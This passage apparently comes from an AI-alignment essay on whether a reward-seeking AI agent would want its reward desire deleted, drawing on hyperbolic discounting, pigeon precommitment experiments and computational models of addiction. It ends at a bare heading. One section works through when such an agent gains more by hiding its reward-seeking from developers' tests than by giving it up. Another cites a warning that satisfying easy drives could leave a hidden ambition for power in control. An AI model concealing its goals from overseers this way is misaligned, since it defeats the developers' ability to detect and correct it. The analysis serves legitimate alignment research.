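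Omohundro gives the extreme example of a machine whose utility is the total time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, so the best thing it can do is change that function. He calls this "very obscure" and doubts that anyone would want to build it. He and Bostrom also mention a more ordinary case, in which an agent deletes part of its utility function because the resources needed to store that part are worth more than it is ever likely to be. An agent that works for presses all day would not have this reason to delete its desire for them.

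The button agent's desire for presses would be self-defeating if thinking about the button used up computing power that it needed for its work, and it couldn't decide to think about the button less. It might then earn more presses by not wanting them, which would give it a reason to accept the procedure. But its reason would be that it wanted more presses, just as the insomniac tries to stop caring about sleep in order to sleep. Frankfurt's unwilling addict also wants to lose his craving, but not so that he can get more of the drug.

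### Giving up reward-seeking to get reward

An agent may also have a reason to change its desires when others can detect them. Bostrom describes an agent that misses out on good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its commitments. It might make keeping them a final goal and let its partners verify the change. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a similar case, in which an agent makes itself value revenge, even when taking revenge harms it, and shows this to its rivals to deter attacks.

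A developer might likewise test its models for reward-seeking, perhaps with a successor to the method of Højmark and colleagues, and retrain any that fail. Suppose the button agent expects 300 presses a year if it keeps its desire undetected, and none if the staff find out. Without the desire, it expects 200 presses for the useful work it would still do out of curiosity. If p is the chance of being caught, keeping the desire yields 300(1 − p) presses on average. This is less than 200 if p is more than one third, in which case the agent should give up the desire.

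The agent could also try to hide the desire. If it has an even chance of being caught, but acting as if it didn't care about the button would reduce that to one in ten, then hiding the desire is worth 270 presses, which is better than giving it up. Bostrom makes a comparable point about an agent that considers becoming altruistic because its choice would be evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will do. That agent could get the same result by always acting altruistically without changing its goals. Hiding is an option unless the staff can read the desire directly, without inferring it from behavior.

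When the button agent agrees to give up its desire for these reasons, it is still seeking reward, because it judges its options only by how many presses they bring. If the staff convinced it that they had stopped testing, it would refuse the procedure, whereas an agent that disliked its own reward-seeking would still want it.

If the procedure works, the agent stops wanting presses, even though it agreed to the procedure in order to get them. The staff might also look for agents that object to reward-seeking. An agent that wants more reward could then have a reason to give itself a genuine second-order preference against seeking it, much as Bostrom's trader gives itself a real commitment to keeping its word.

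## How competing drives can turn an agent against one of its own desires

An agent that stops wanting button presses in order to get more of them doesn't object to the button, whereas people who want to quit a drug usually do object to the drug. In 2025, a commenter on *Reward button alignment* raised the drug comparison with Byrnes. The commenter thought that a clever agent trained with the button might, like these people, want to get rid of the desire its programmers had given it, and do so.

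Byrnes replied that people want to stop wanting a drug because their many innate drives give them many preferences, and the drug's appeal is only one of these. His instructions for the button agent call for reducing the other drives to zero first, which he thinks would solve the problem. He compares the result to clinical depression, in which favourite music, popularity at school and satisfying curiosity all lose their appeal. If the button still motivates the agent in that state, no other desire competes with it.

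This seems right about an agent with a single desire, which would have no reason to want that desire gone. But it doesn't explain why an agent with several desires would turn against one of them. Competition alone can't be the reason, because the deletion proof showed that an agent that always acts on the total of its desires can't gain by deleting any of them. Something else must happen in a person who would be glad to lose a craving.

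### When deleting a desire pays

Suppose an agent can spend the afternoon either pressing the button itself or doing work it also cares about. In the morning, it rates an afternoon of pressing at 4 and an afternoon of work at 6. When the afternoon comes and the button is within reach, its rating of pressing rises to 8. It still rates work at 6, so it presses. By its morning ratings, it gets 4 when it could have had 6.

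If someone offers in the morning to delete the desire for presses, a planning agent can predict that without it, it would work all afternoon, so it gains 2 by accepting. The table compares this case with two variations, all scored by the morning ratings.

| Situation | Keeps the desire | Deletes the desire | Gain from deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing rises from 4 to 8, work is worth 6 | Presses, 4 | Works, 6 | 2 |
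| Pressing stays at 4, work is worth 6 | Works, 6 | Works, 6 | 0 |
| Pressing rises from 4 to 8, work is worth 0 | Presses, 4 | Has nothing it wants to do, 0 | −4 |

If pressing stays at 4, the agent works whether or not it has the desire, so deleting the desire changes nothing. If the programmers have followed Byrnes's advice and work is worth 0, deleting the desire would mean giving up the only thing the agent wants.

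So the agent gains by deleting a desire only if a rival desire outranks it during planning and the agent would reverse that ranking when it chooses. Such a change in ranking is a preference reversal. Byrnes's reply removes the rival desire. The deletion proof excluded reversals by assuming that the agent would act on the same evaluation it used when it considered the offer.

The agent's answer also depends on when it is asked. With the button in reach, it rates pressing at 8 and working at 6, so deleting its desire to press would leave it 2 points worse off, and it refuses. An experimenter who made the offer only once could find the agent either for or against deletion.

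Removing the rival desire may be difficult. Something, probably curiosity, has to motivate the agent while it learns about the world before the first press, and switching off that source of reward doesn't immediately erase the values the agent learned from it. With a step size of one half, one unrewarded afternoon of work would lower the value of work from 6 to 3, below the 4 for pressing. But the agent has to do the work to learn that it is no longer rewarded. If it presses every afternoon, it may keep valuing work at 6 every morning, which would still give it a reason to accept deletion.

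### How waiting reverses a preference

The example simply assumed that pressing would become more attractive in the afternoon. Psychologists have a well-studied reason to expect something like this in animals and people, who tend to discount delayed rewards steeply at first and then more gently. Zentall (2021), in *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination*, gives the usual formula, which describes a hyperbola:

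V = R/(1 + kD)

Here R is the size of the reward, D is the delay before it arrives, and k measures how impatient the individual is. With k = 1, we can compare 2 units of food with 4 units that arrive four seconds later.

| When the smaller reward is due | Value of 2 units | Value of 4 units, four seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 2/1 = 2.00 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| In 3 seconds | 2/4 = 0.50 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
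| In 10 seconds | 2/11 = 0.18 | 4/15 = 0.27 |

From ten seconds away, the larger reward looks better. The two are equally valuable when the smaller one is three seconds away, and after that the smaller one looks better. Both become more valuable as they get closer, but the smaller one's value rises faster at the end.

The exponential discounting in most reinforcement learning never makes an agent's preference reverse as the rewards get closer. It gives the smaller reward a value of 2γᵀ when it is T seconds away, and the larger one a value of 4γᵀ⁺⁴. Dividing the second value by the first gives 2γ⁴, which doesn't depend on T. If γ is 0.9, the ratio is about 1.31 and the agent prefers the larger reward at any distance. If γ is 0.8, the ratio is about 0.82 and it always prefers the smaller one. An exponential discounter can therefore be very impatient without ever changing its preference. Zentall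 notes that the exponential formula could produce a reversal if the smaller reward had a steeper discount rate than the larger one, but the hyperbolic formula needs only one rate for both.

Preference reversals don't require an exactly hyperbolic discount curve. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2010) point out in *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making* that, if value depends only on a reward's size and delay, exponential decay is the only form of discounting that rules out reversals.

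The agent's situation can also change between the plan and the choice. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* discusses reversals triggered by a cue, and argues that reinforcement learning can handle them because it ties an action's value to the current situation. In the button example, seeing the button might be enough to raise the value of pressing from 4 to 8, however long the agent has waited.

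### Pigeons that gave up an option

If an agent's preference is going to reverse, it may serve its current preference better by removing the tempting option now. Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, choice and self-control*, tested whether pigeons would remove such an option. Given a choice between two seconds' access to grain immediately and four seconds' access after a four-second delay, the birds always took the smaller, immediate reward.

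The experimenters then added an earlier choice between two options, both of which began with a wait of T seconds. After the wait, one option offered the same two rewards and the other offered only the large delayed reward. When T was short, the pigeons kept both rewards available and went on to take the small one, but when T was long, they gave up the small one in advance. Zentall describes a version in which the pigeons made the earlier choice ten seconds ahead.

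The wait was equally long either way, so a bird couldn't shorten it by committing. Changing T also tested whether the pigeons simply disliked having two options, since they should then have avoided them at short delays as well. With k = 1, the hyperbola puts the reversal for these rewards at three seconds, but k varies between individuals, so the formula predicts only that a longer wait will favour the larger reward.

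In 1974 the psychiatrist George Ainslie published an experiment in which pigeons had to take an extra step to commit themselves to waiting for a larger reward. His ten birds got a small amount of food at once if they pecked a key, and a larger amount later if they didn't. Most of them pecked on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then gave them an earlier chance to peck a key of a different colour, which prevented the small, immediate reward from being offered. Only three of the ten learned to peck this key consistently. Those three didn't peck it when it had no effect on the later option, so they weren't pecking it just because they liked its colour or liked pecking in general.

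A bird might also take the small reward because the next trial then starts sooner. Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, removed this advantage in a later experiment with six pigeons by making every trial last 60 seconds.

Commitment can also be partial. *Commitment using punishment* (1996) describes an experiment in which pigeons could choose an arrangement that punished them for taking a smaller, sooner reward. They chose it more as the delays grew, but the small reward remained available, and occasionally a bird took it and was punished, a worse outcome than if it had not committed at all. This is what one would expect if the early choice changed the bird's options but not its appetite.

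In all of these experiments, the birds chose between smaller and larger amounts of grain. The results are good evidence that an animal's choices can depart from its earlier preferences and that some animals will act beforehand to prevent this, but they don't suggest that any pigeon wanted to be less hungry.

Byrnes's reply has a gap. Zeroing an agent's other drives rules out a wish to lose its desire for button presses, as Byrnes says, but it doesn't rule out every form of self-restraint. The agent could still have a conflict between one press now and two presses later. If its preferences reversed as the pigeons' did, it might lock the button away for an hour. But it would still refuse to have the desire deleted, because without it the agent wouldn't want the later presses either.

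### A learner with many discount rates

The hyperbola describes what the pigeons did, but it is hard to build a learner that behaves this way. Ordinary temporal-difference learning stores one value for each situation and passes it back one step at a time. Suppose a learner values having both rewards available more than having only the larger one. If the same wait comes before each situation, discounting shrinks both values by the same factor, so the learner prefers to keep both rewards available however long the wait is.

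Kurth-Nelson and Redish compared four published ways of producing hyperbolic discounting in temporal-difference learning and found that three of them could not precommit. One of the three applies the hyperbolic formula to the time the learner spends in a single situation. This works for one long wait, but the calculation restarts at each new situation, so it runs into the difficulty just described. The other two keep a running average of reward and use it to set how quickly value falls with delay. This produces a hyperbola when a single path leads to a single reward. When the learner has a choice, the average no longer matches the reward at the end of either path, so the discounting is no longer hyperbolic.

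The fourth model, which Kurth-Nelson and Redish had proposed a year earlier, runs many simple learners side by side. Each one discounts exponentially at its own rate and keeps its own estimates, and the agent acts on the average of them all. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average discount comes out as a hyperbola:

∫₀¹ γᴰ dγ = 1/(1 + D)

Two learners are enough to show why this allows a reversal. Both face the same rewards as the pigeons, but one discounts quickly (γ = 0.5 per second) and the other slowly (γ = 0.9).

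| Reward | Fast learner | Slow learner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units now | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 units in 4 seconds | 0.25 | 2.62 | 1.44 |
| 2 units in 10 seconds | 0.002 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 4 units in 14 seconds | 0.0002 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

The fast learner prefers the smaller reward from any distance, and the slow learner always prefers the larger one. When the rewards are close, the fast learner's strong preference determines the average. From ten seconds away, the fast learner assigns almost no value to either reward, so the slow learner's preference determines the average, and the agent's preference reverses even though neither learner's does.

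Kurth-Nelson and Redish used 1,000 learners in their main simulation. The agent could have a reward of 10 after one step or a reward of 50 after 50 steps, and it took the smaller one 5.2 times as often as the larger. But when it could commit itself 100 steps beforehand, it gave up the smaller reward 2.3 times as often as it kept the choice open. The simple hyperbola roughly accounts for both results. Under it, the smaller reward is worth 5 and the larger about 1 at the moment of choice, but 100 steps earlier they are worth about 0.1 and 0.33. When the smaller reward was made large enough, the agent stopped precommitting, because it then valued that reward more even in advance.

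In *Don't Let Me Do That!*, a review of this work, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012) use the model to predict that the most impulsive agents will show the strongest preference for precommitment, provided the gap between committing and choosing is long enough. A patient agent gains little from committing because it will often wait for the larger reward anyway. An impulsive agent will almost never wait, and when the choice is still far enough off, it values the larger reward enough to see this as a real loss.

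The length of the gap matters because a more impulsive agent switches to the smaller reward earlier. With the pigeons' rewards, the two options are equally attractive when the smaller one is 4 − 1/k seconds away, which is two seconds for an agent with k = 0.5 and 3.9 seconds for one with k = 10. If both agents can commit to the larger reward three seconds before the smaller one is due, only the patient agent, with k = 0.5, should do so.

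Small differences in the shape of the discount curve can also change the prediction. Kurth-Nelson and Redish took two people whose measured curves fitted nearly the same hyperbola, and calculated how each would choose between $100 at once and $150 a day later if they could commit six days in advance. The model predicted that one would mildly prefer the $100 and refuse to commit, while the other would strongly prefer the $100 and choose to commit. Neither person had been offered this deal, but the calculations suggest that a single measure of someone's impatience may be a poor guide to whether they will restrain themselves.

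The review also considers another source of preference reversals, in which separate brain systems take turns controlling behavior. A planning system might prefer the larger reward throughout. When the smaller reward is close, an automatic tendency to approach food makes it more attractive, and the animal takes it. Earlier, that tendency is inactive, so the planning system can remove the option of taking the smaller reward. This account might fit the button agent better than hyperbolic discounting does. The agent could have a patient planning system that can't suppress a trained reaction to seeing the button.

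The explanations differ in how much the agent has to know about itself. An agent with many discount rates can learn to precommit from experience alone, because giving up the small reward leads to outcomes it values more. In an agent with separate systems, the planner would foresee the impulsive choice and act to prevent it. Kurth-Nelson and Redish say that nobody yet knows how much precommitment depends on this kind of insight, though some psychologists assume it always does.

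### Would an artificial agent's preferences reverse?

Most artificial agents discount exponentially at a single rate, so the passage of time alone won't reverse their preferences, but designers can change this. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) describes trained agents in which one neural network learns many value estimates, each with its own discount rate. The agents combine these into an estimate that is close to hyperbolic.

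They also found that learning over many horizons at once often improved Rainbow, a strong game-playing agent. A developer with no interest in hyperbolic discounting might therefore give an agent many discount rates just to improve its performance. This would lead to reversals only if the agent acted on a combination of the estimates. If it learned all of them but followed only the one with γ = 0.99, it would stay consistent.

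Fedus and colleagues argue that hyperbolic discounting could be reasonable. If a stranger offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow, many people would take the million because the promise might fall through. If the choice is between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day, because a promise that has held for a year probably won't fail on the last night. An agent that knows its risk per day should discount exponentially. An agent that is uncertain about the risk should average the exponential curves for each possible risk, and for one natural distribution of risks the average is exactly the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + kt).

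Uncertainty about risk can give a careful agent a hyperbolic discount curve without putting it in conflict with its future self. Suppose k = 1 per day and the agent can take $1 million now or wait a day for a promised $1.1 million. On the first day, it thinks the promise has an even chance of lasting until tomorrow, so it values the $1.1 million at $550,000 and takes the million. If the choice instead comes after 365 days and the promise is still good, the agent has learned that the risk is probably small. It now puts the chance of one more day at 366/367, which makes the later offer worth about $1.097 million, so it waits, as it had planned. Its preferences would reverse only if it returned to its original estimate of the risk every morning.

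An agent whose preferences will reverse can plan around the reversal only if it foresees it. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) studies agents that multiply every immediate cost by a factor b. A "naive" agent believes it will stop doing this in future, while a "sophisticated" one knows it won't. Suppose b is 2 and a task costs 1 on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday.

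On Thursday, doing the task right away feels like a burden of 2 and doing it on Friday feels like 1.5, so the naive agent puts it off. On Friday, doing it right away feels like 3 and waiting until Saturday feels like 2.25, so the agent puts it off again. The sophisticated agent predicts on Thursday that it would put the task off on Friday, so it compares 2 now with 2.25 on Saturday and does the task at once.

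A naive button agent would therefore turn down the morning offer to have its desire deleted. It would expect to spend the afternoon working, as it currently prefers, so it would see no benefit in deletion. An observer might mistake the agent's failure to predict its own behavior for contentment with its desire.

Foreseeing its own weakness can leave an agent worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a naive agent collecting rewards always gets at least 1/b of the best possible total, but a sophisticated one may get an exponentially smaller share as the problem grows. A button agent might reason that it will give in by the evening anyway, so it may as well press now. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that removing a small fraction of the available moves can recover much of the loss. An agent that understands its weakness but can't restrict its own options would therefore have a strong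 reason to want a lock on the button.

### Locking the button and losing the desire

Kurth-Nelson and Redish distinguish precommitment from self-control, which means resisting an option that is still available. Neither requires an opinion about the desire itself.

In the example with values of 4, 6 and 8, a lock on the button is worth exactly as much to the agent as deletion, since either one gets it an afternoon of work. The two come apart when the desire is sometimes useful. Suppose the agent has work to do on five days a week and nothing else to do on the other two. These are its totals for the week, again by its morning ratings:

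- If it changes nothing, it presses every day and gets 7 × 4 = 28.
- If it deletes the desire, it works for five days, does nothing it values on the other two, and gets 5 × 6 = 30.
- If it locks the button on working days only, it gets 5 × 6 + 2 × 4 = 38.

The agent would rather delete the desire than carry on as it is, but it would much rather have the lock. If an experimenter offered only the lock and the agent took it, the experimenter would learn nothing about whether the agent would also accept deletion.

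An agent may also lock the button away without expecting its will to fail. *Conquering the inner couch potato* reports an experiment in which people chose between a small immediate reward and a larger delayed one. When people chose without committing themselves, a model in which they maximised their motivation fitted every participant better than one in which their willpower lapsed. On this account, people may commit themselves in order to feel more motivated for the harder option. An agent might similarly lock the button away to make its work more appealing, rather than to restrain a desire it distrusts.

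A more basic doubt is whether the pigeons have any preference about what motivates them. A pigeon that pecks the earlier key changes what it will be able to do, but it doesn't need such a preference to do this. In the model with many discount rates, the agent learns that some situations lead to better outcomes than others, and nothing in it represents a desire. Frankfurt's wanton could behave the same way.

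A planner is different if it accepts deletion of its desire for presses in the morning because it predicts that this desire would otherwise override its desire to work. It wants to be moved by one desire and not the other, which is enough for a second-order volition, and its reason comes from the work it cares about. This makes it a closer match for Frankfurt's unwilling addict than an agent that gives up the desire for presses in order to escape detection and earn more of them. So Byrnes's commenter had a point, at least about agents that have a rival desire, preferences that reverse, and enough foresight to predict the reversal.

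### Whether conflicting desires amount to an inner battle

Byrnes returned to the subject later in 2025, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. He writes that it is normal for people to want candy and wish they didn't, or to dislike homework and wish they liked it. He accepts that an AI might feel torn between conflicting desires for things in the world, but he doesn't think this leads to the internal battles people are used to. He says that when people reflect, the desires they endorse can "scheme against" their urges. He attributes this mainly to a social drive that he expects most future AIs to lack, so he expects reflection to help those AIs only to find better ways to get what they already want.

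This seems inconsistent with his earlier reply, which attributed the wish to stop wanting a drug to competing drives in general. He may have meant that the social drive is the most important of them. If so, an agent could have curiosity, hunger and a love of its work alongside the desire for presses, and still not react to its craving as a person would.

Byrnes argues mainly that an agent with two desires will tend to divide its time between them and be content to go on doing so. This is convincing if the agent's preferences stay the same between planning and choosing, but an agent whose preferences reverse can't settle into such a division. In the morning it wants to work all afternoon, and in the afternoon it wants to press the reward button. It may hide the key to the button before lunch and look for it afterward. Each time it is pursuing what it wants as effectively as it can, as Byrnes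 says, but from outside this would look much like a battle between the two desires.

However, the morning agent objects to the desire only because acting on it would lose an afternoon's work. If the work were cancelled, the agent would happily press the button all day. Someone who is ashamed of a craving may want to be free of it even when giving in would do them no harm, an attitude many people would recognise in themselves. Competing drives and reversals don't explain that attitude, and Byrnes's later claim seems strongest there.

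### Drives that are easy to satisfy

Most people have strong desires that they never think of removing, such as hunger, which returns several times a day and can override almost anything else if it goes on long enough. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* uses hunger as its model for a harmless unintended motive. Evolution made people care a great deal about food, but this is compatible with being a good person because a meal today is usually cheap.

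The button example suggests why such a drive is seldom unwelcome. Suppose one press takes a minute and satisfies the agent until the next day. The agent can press once for 4 and still do nearly a full afternoon's work for 6. If it deleted the desire to press, it would lose the 4. This holds even if the value of pressing rises to 8 at the moment of choice, since giving in takes only a minute. The agent still has a rival desire and a reversal, but together they no longer give it a reason to delete the desire, because it can both press and work.

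Byrnes describes the brain's reward function as rewarding eating when hungry, so a meal is worth less to someone who has just had one. But the button in his essay delivers the same reward at the hundredth press as at the first, and under temporal-difference learning the agent has no reason to want the next press any less. Designers could write a reward function that temporarily stops rewarding repeated presses. An agent trained on it might be much less likely to turn against its desire for the button, and also less likely to do much to get a second press.

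Redwood Research thinks some forms of reward-seeking could be as easy to satisfy as hunger. If a model wants a high score from a grader, developers can assign that score without changing the deployed model. Redwood's essay describes a hypothetical system called Alex that wouldn't trade a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1% chance of a reward of 0. Alex's developers promise it a reward of 1 on every task unless they catch it undermining their control, plus a small bonus for good work. Once its desire for reward is satisfied, Alex might pay more attention to other things it cares about, such as being helpful.

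In that situation Alex would have little reason to want its reward-seeking gone. It would have more reason if reward were scarce and Alex could get it only by doing sloppy work that looked good. Redwood Research observes that almost anyone would lie, cheat or steal if they had no other way to eat. A decent person in that position might well wish they didn't feel hunger, even though their hunger would be no different from anyone else's.

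Satisfying a drive also gives the remaining desires more influence. Redwood Research warns that if a system's motives were 90% easy to satisfy and 10% a hidden ambition for power, satisfying the easy part would leave the system driven almost entirely by that ambition, apart from its continuing fear of getting caught. Such a system might stop seeking reward for most of the day because it had enough, even if it had nothing against reward.

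## What human addiction shows, and where the comparison fails

Some people keep taking a drug that they say they want to give up. A. David Redish, co-author of the work on precommitment described earlier, calls this one of the most common popular descriptions of addiction. But Redish (2021) notes in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* that mathematical models of addiction have not emphasised this conflict, because it is hard to study in animals that can't talk, and ethics limits experiments on people. The models mainly explain why someone keeps taking a drug. A model that doesn't also explain why they mind taking it is a poor guide to whether a machine would mind seeking reward.

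### Wanting without liking

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge showed that seeking a reward can occur without enjoying it. They measured the facial expressions rats make when they taste something pleasant or disgusting. Changing the rats' dopamine signals affected what reinforced their behavior but didn't change these expressions, whereas changing their opioid signals did. Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine produces "wanting", the pull of a reward or a cue for it, and that "liking", the pleasure itself, depends on something else.

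The review *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) describes mice that cannot make dopamine and would starve surrounded by tasty food. They are strong enough to eat, since they readily climb the walls of their cages. When helped to feed, they eat normal amounts and still prefer sugar to blander food. The review also explains how addiction could exaggerate wanting. Repeated drug use makes the dopamine system respond more strongly to the drug and its cues. A meal relieves hunger, but this change persists, so a cue can trigger craving long after withdrawal has ended.

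Wanting can even attach to something painful. *The Erotic Button*, an online essay about brain stimulation, describes an experiment by Berridge and David Nguyen with an electrified rod. A rat shocked by such a rod normally buries it under its bedding. The experimenters stimulated the rats' reward circuits whenever the animals came close to the rod, and the rats went back to touch it again and again. When the stimulation stopped, they buried it.

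None of this required the rats to object to what they wanted. A person who no longer enjoys a drug has lost one reason to approve of his desire for it, but he may not care. Someone else may enjoy the drug a great deal and still want to quit for the sake of her children.

The button agent probably couldn't even report that it no longer enjoyed the presses. Its value function corresponds to wanting because it guides the agent's decisions, but nothing in Byrnes's design separately records enjoyment. The closest thing is the reward number, and if that fell, the agent's value estimate would fall too after a few presses.

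### A prediction error that learning can't cancel

The best-known mathematical account of drug addiction comes from Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004). It builds on evidence that dopamine carries the prediction error of temporal-difference learning. A surprising reward produces a burst of dopamine, but once the animal fully expects the reward, the burst at delivery disappears and learning stops. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, however well the animal predicted the dose. Redish wrote the error as

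δ = max{γᵈ[R(s′) + V(s′)] − V(s) + D, D}

Here s and s′ are again the situations before and after, d is the delay, and D is the surge the drug causes chemically. For an ordinary reward, D is zero and the animal learns in the usual way. For a drug, the error never falls below D, so each dose raises the value of whatever led to it.

The table compares an ordinary reward of 1 with a drug that gives the same reward plus a surge of 0.2. The step size is one half, and there is no discounting.

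| Times taken | Value of ordinary reward | Value of drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10.75 |

Without the "max" in the formula, the drug's value would settle at 1.2, as if the drug were a slightly larger ordinary reward.

Redish's simulated agent chooses between options in proportion to their values. Given a choice between the drug and a rival reward worth 2, it would take the drug about 47% of the time after ten doses and 84% after a hundred. The rival reward still affects its choices, but less as the doses add up. In his simulations, a rising price reduced drug-taking about half as steeply as it reduced the pursuit of natural rewards. Redish thought it highly unlikely that real values grow without limit, and he ran a version in which each dose made dopamine 1% less effective. The values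 then stayed finite, and the behavior remained similar.

The experiments that tested the model gave mixed results. If an animal has already learned that a tone signals food, and the experimenter adds a light, the animal learns little about the light because the food is no surprise. This effect is called "blocking". In Redish's model, a drug always produces a prediction error, so an animal given a drug instead of food should learn about the light too. In 2007, Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler found that blocking occurred even with a drug as the reward. Jaffe and colleagues suspected that the model might apply only to some animals, and in 2014 they compared food with nicotine. All their rats showed blocking with food, and most showed it with nicotine. The rats that responded most strongly to nicotine showed no blocking with it, as the model predicts.

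In a different test in 2010, Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. According to the model, the remaining lever should have gained value, because even a small dose adds some, but the results didn't fit this prediction. Redish had also predicted two bursts of dopamine, one at the cue and one at the drug. Researchers observed both, though in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) revised the theory so that long-term use raises the threshold for what counts as rewarding, and the revised theory allows for blocking with cocaine.

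Redish now thinks that many different faults can lead to addiction and that most animals that take drugs never develop the runaway valuation he described. His original model may fit a vulnerable minority.

Even for them, it doesn't explain the wish to quit. The simulated agent has one set of values. Once it rates the drug at 10.75 and everything else at 2, it will both plan to take the drug and take it, and it will refuse a cure. (Redish's full model also produces hyperbolic discounting, so its preferences can reverse, but he doesn't regard that as the fundamental cause of addiction.) Redish calls addiction "inherently irrational", but an agent with this fault couldn't notice it, because the only values it could use to judge the drug are the ones the drug has distorted.

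### When a habit and a plan disagree

An addict can object to the drug only if they have some evaluation that the drug has not inflated, or has inflated less. Hierarchical models allow for one by dividing a decision into levels. When someone goes to get a coffee, for example, the top level might choose the café, a middle level the route, and the lowest level each step.

Palod, Baths and colleagues (2025), in *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use such a model to explain what researchers call a "self-described mistake", in which addicts respond strongly to drug-related choices but report that the drug is worth little to them. Each level learns from the one above it. Leaving out discounting, the prediction error at level n is

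δₙ = rₙ + Vₙ₊₁ − Qₙ + D

where rₙ is the reward, Vₙ₊₁ is the value that the level above gives to what comes next, and Qₙ is level n's own estimate. D is a fixed bonus when the agent is heading for the drug and zero otherwise. Learning stops when the error reaches zero, which leaves Qₙ higher than the level above would justify by exactly D. The next level down inherits this inflated value and adds another D.

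In the simulated task, food gives 15 points, while the drug gives 15 and then a punishment of 10. Palod and colleagues set D at 3, but a bonus of 6 shows the effect more clearly. If the top level learns the true totals, the levels end up with these values:

| Level | Food | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 15 | 5 |
| Middle | 15 | 11 |
| Habit | 15 | 17 |

An agent that acts on its habit level takes the drug, even though its planning level still assigns food three times the value. Palod and colleagues also found that steeper discounting increased drug-seeking at every level, presumably because it reduces the weight of the later punishment.

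By its own estimate, a planner with these values could gain 10 points from a procedure that removed the bonus below it. This resembles the preference reversals in the previous section, except that here both rankings exist at the same time. The model therefore gives a reason for a second-order preference, but it does not contain one, because the simulated planner has no concept of its own habits and no such procedure is available to it.

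Experiments with rats support the basic division between habits and plans. In Redish's example, a rat learns to press a lever for cheese, and an experimenter then pairs the cheese with a drug that causes nausea. The rat stops pressing if its training was brief, but after long training it keeps pressing for cheese it no longer wants. Several addictive drugs seem to push animals towards this inflexible state. The evidence from people is weaker. Shimomura, Kato and Morita (2021), in *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, note that human addicts often adjust when an outcome loses its value, though studies disagree. Redish also observes that someone who robs a shop to pay for drugs isn't acting out a well-practised habit.

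The philosopher Neil Levy uses facts like these to argue that addicts change their minds. In *Addiction as a disorder of belief* (2014), he says he thinks a cue for the drug leads the addict to judge that taking it is best, all things considered, and that this judgement later reverses. He still calls this a loss of control, since no new evidence prompted the change. His account of the mechanism relies on a general theory that the brain predicts its own inputs, which he admits is somewhat speculative. An older view treats addiction as compulsion. Holton and Berridge (2014) illustrate it with an alcoholic, described and possibly invented by William James, who said he would walk in front of a firing cannon to reach a keg of rum. Levy finds it implausible that an irresistible urge could carry someone through raising money, finding a dealer, driving there and preparing the dose.

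The two accounts predict different responses to an offer of a cure. If Levy is right, an addict with the drug in front of him would turn down a cure he had begged for that morning, whereas on the hierarchical account he might accept it while still reaching for the drug.

### Whether addicts want to stop

Most addicts eventually quit, according to the psychologist Gene Heyman, whose work Levy cites. In Heyman's view, they quit for ordinary reasons, and they quit for good when they have something rewarding enough to compete with the drug. Population surveys are the right place to look for this pattern, since clinics mostly treat people who haven't managed to quit alone.

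High rates of quitting count against the idea that addiction makes all other rewards irrelevant. They are weaker evidence about whether addicts disapprove of their desire. A person who quits when a child is born may have hated the craving for years, or may now want something else more, as Frankfurt's wanton could. The effort that many addicts put into avoiding drugs, which Levy also mentions, is better evidence of a conflict. But someone who stays away from a dealer's street is trying not to act on the desire, and may or may not want to lose it.

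Some treatment programmes use contingency management, giving people vouchers for staying off drugs. Redish links its success to experiments in which people choosing between cocaine and money took less cocaine as the amount of money rose. His model also offers a reason why vouchers don't always work, and predicts that they will work best early, before the drug's value has grown too large. Earning a voucher doesn't show whether a patient wanted to quit all along and needed help, or only wanted the voucher. The same difficulty arose when the button agent agreed to give up its desire in order to earn more presses.

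Rats' choices are easier to interpret because the animals can't have been responding to blame or good intentions. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose either intravenous cocaine or water sweetened with saccharin, but not both. 94% of the rats preferred saccharin. Because saccharin contains no calories, the researchers repeated the test with ordinary sugar and found the same preference.

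This was surprising because cocaine acts so strongly on the dopamine system. Clark (2014), in *Disordered gambling*, reports that intravenous stimulants raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens at least fivefold, while food raised it by 37% in one study. Yet rats that had used cocaine for a long time still mostly chose sugar, and only around 10% reliably preferred cocaine. So the size of the dopamine signal doesn't determine what an animal will choose when it has alternatives.

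Other tests seem to give the opposite result. When experimenters double the number of lever presses required for each successive dose, rats will work harder for cocaine than for saccharin. Redish suspects that rats rely on habit when working for a single reward and on planning when choosing between two rewards, and that cocaine has a different value in each system. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, a follow-up to the saccharin study, measured the preference by increasing the work required for sweet water, to as much as 16 times that for cocaine, until the rats switched to cocaine. It concluded that most rats valued cocaine less than sweet water.

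A rat in a cage with only a cocaine lever may look entirely devoted to cocaine because nothing else is available. The same may be true of Byrnes's button agent, whose programmers have removed everything else it might want. But alternatives would not necessarily change the result, since a minority of rats chose cocaine even when they had another option.

### A patient with her own reward button

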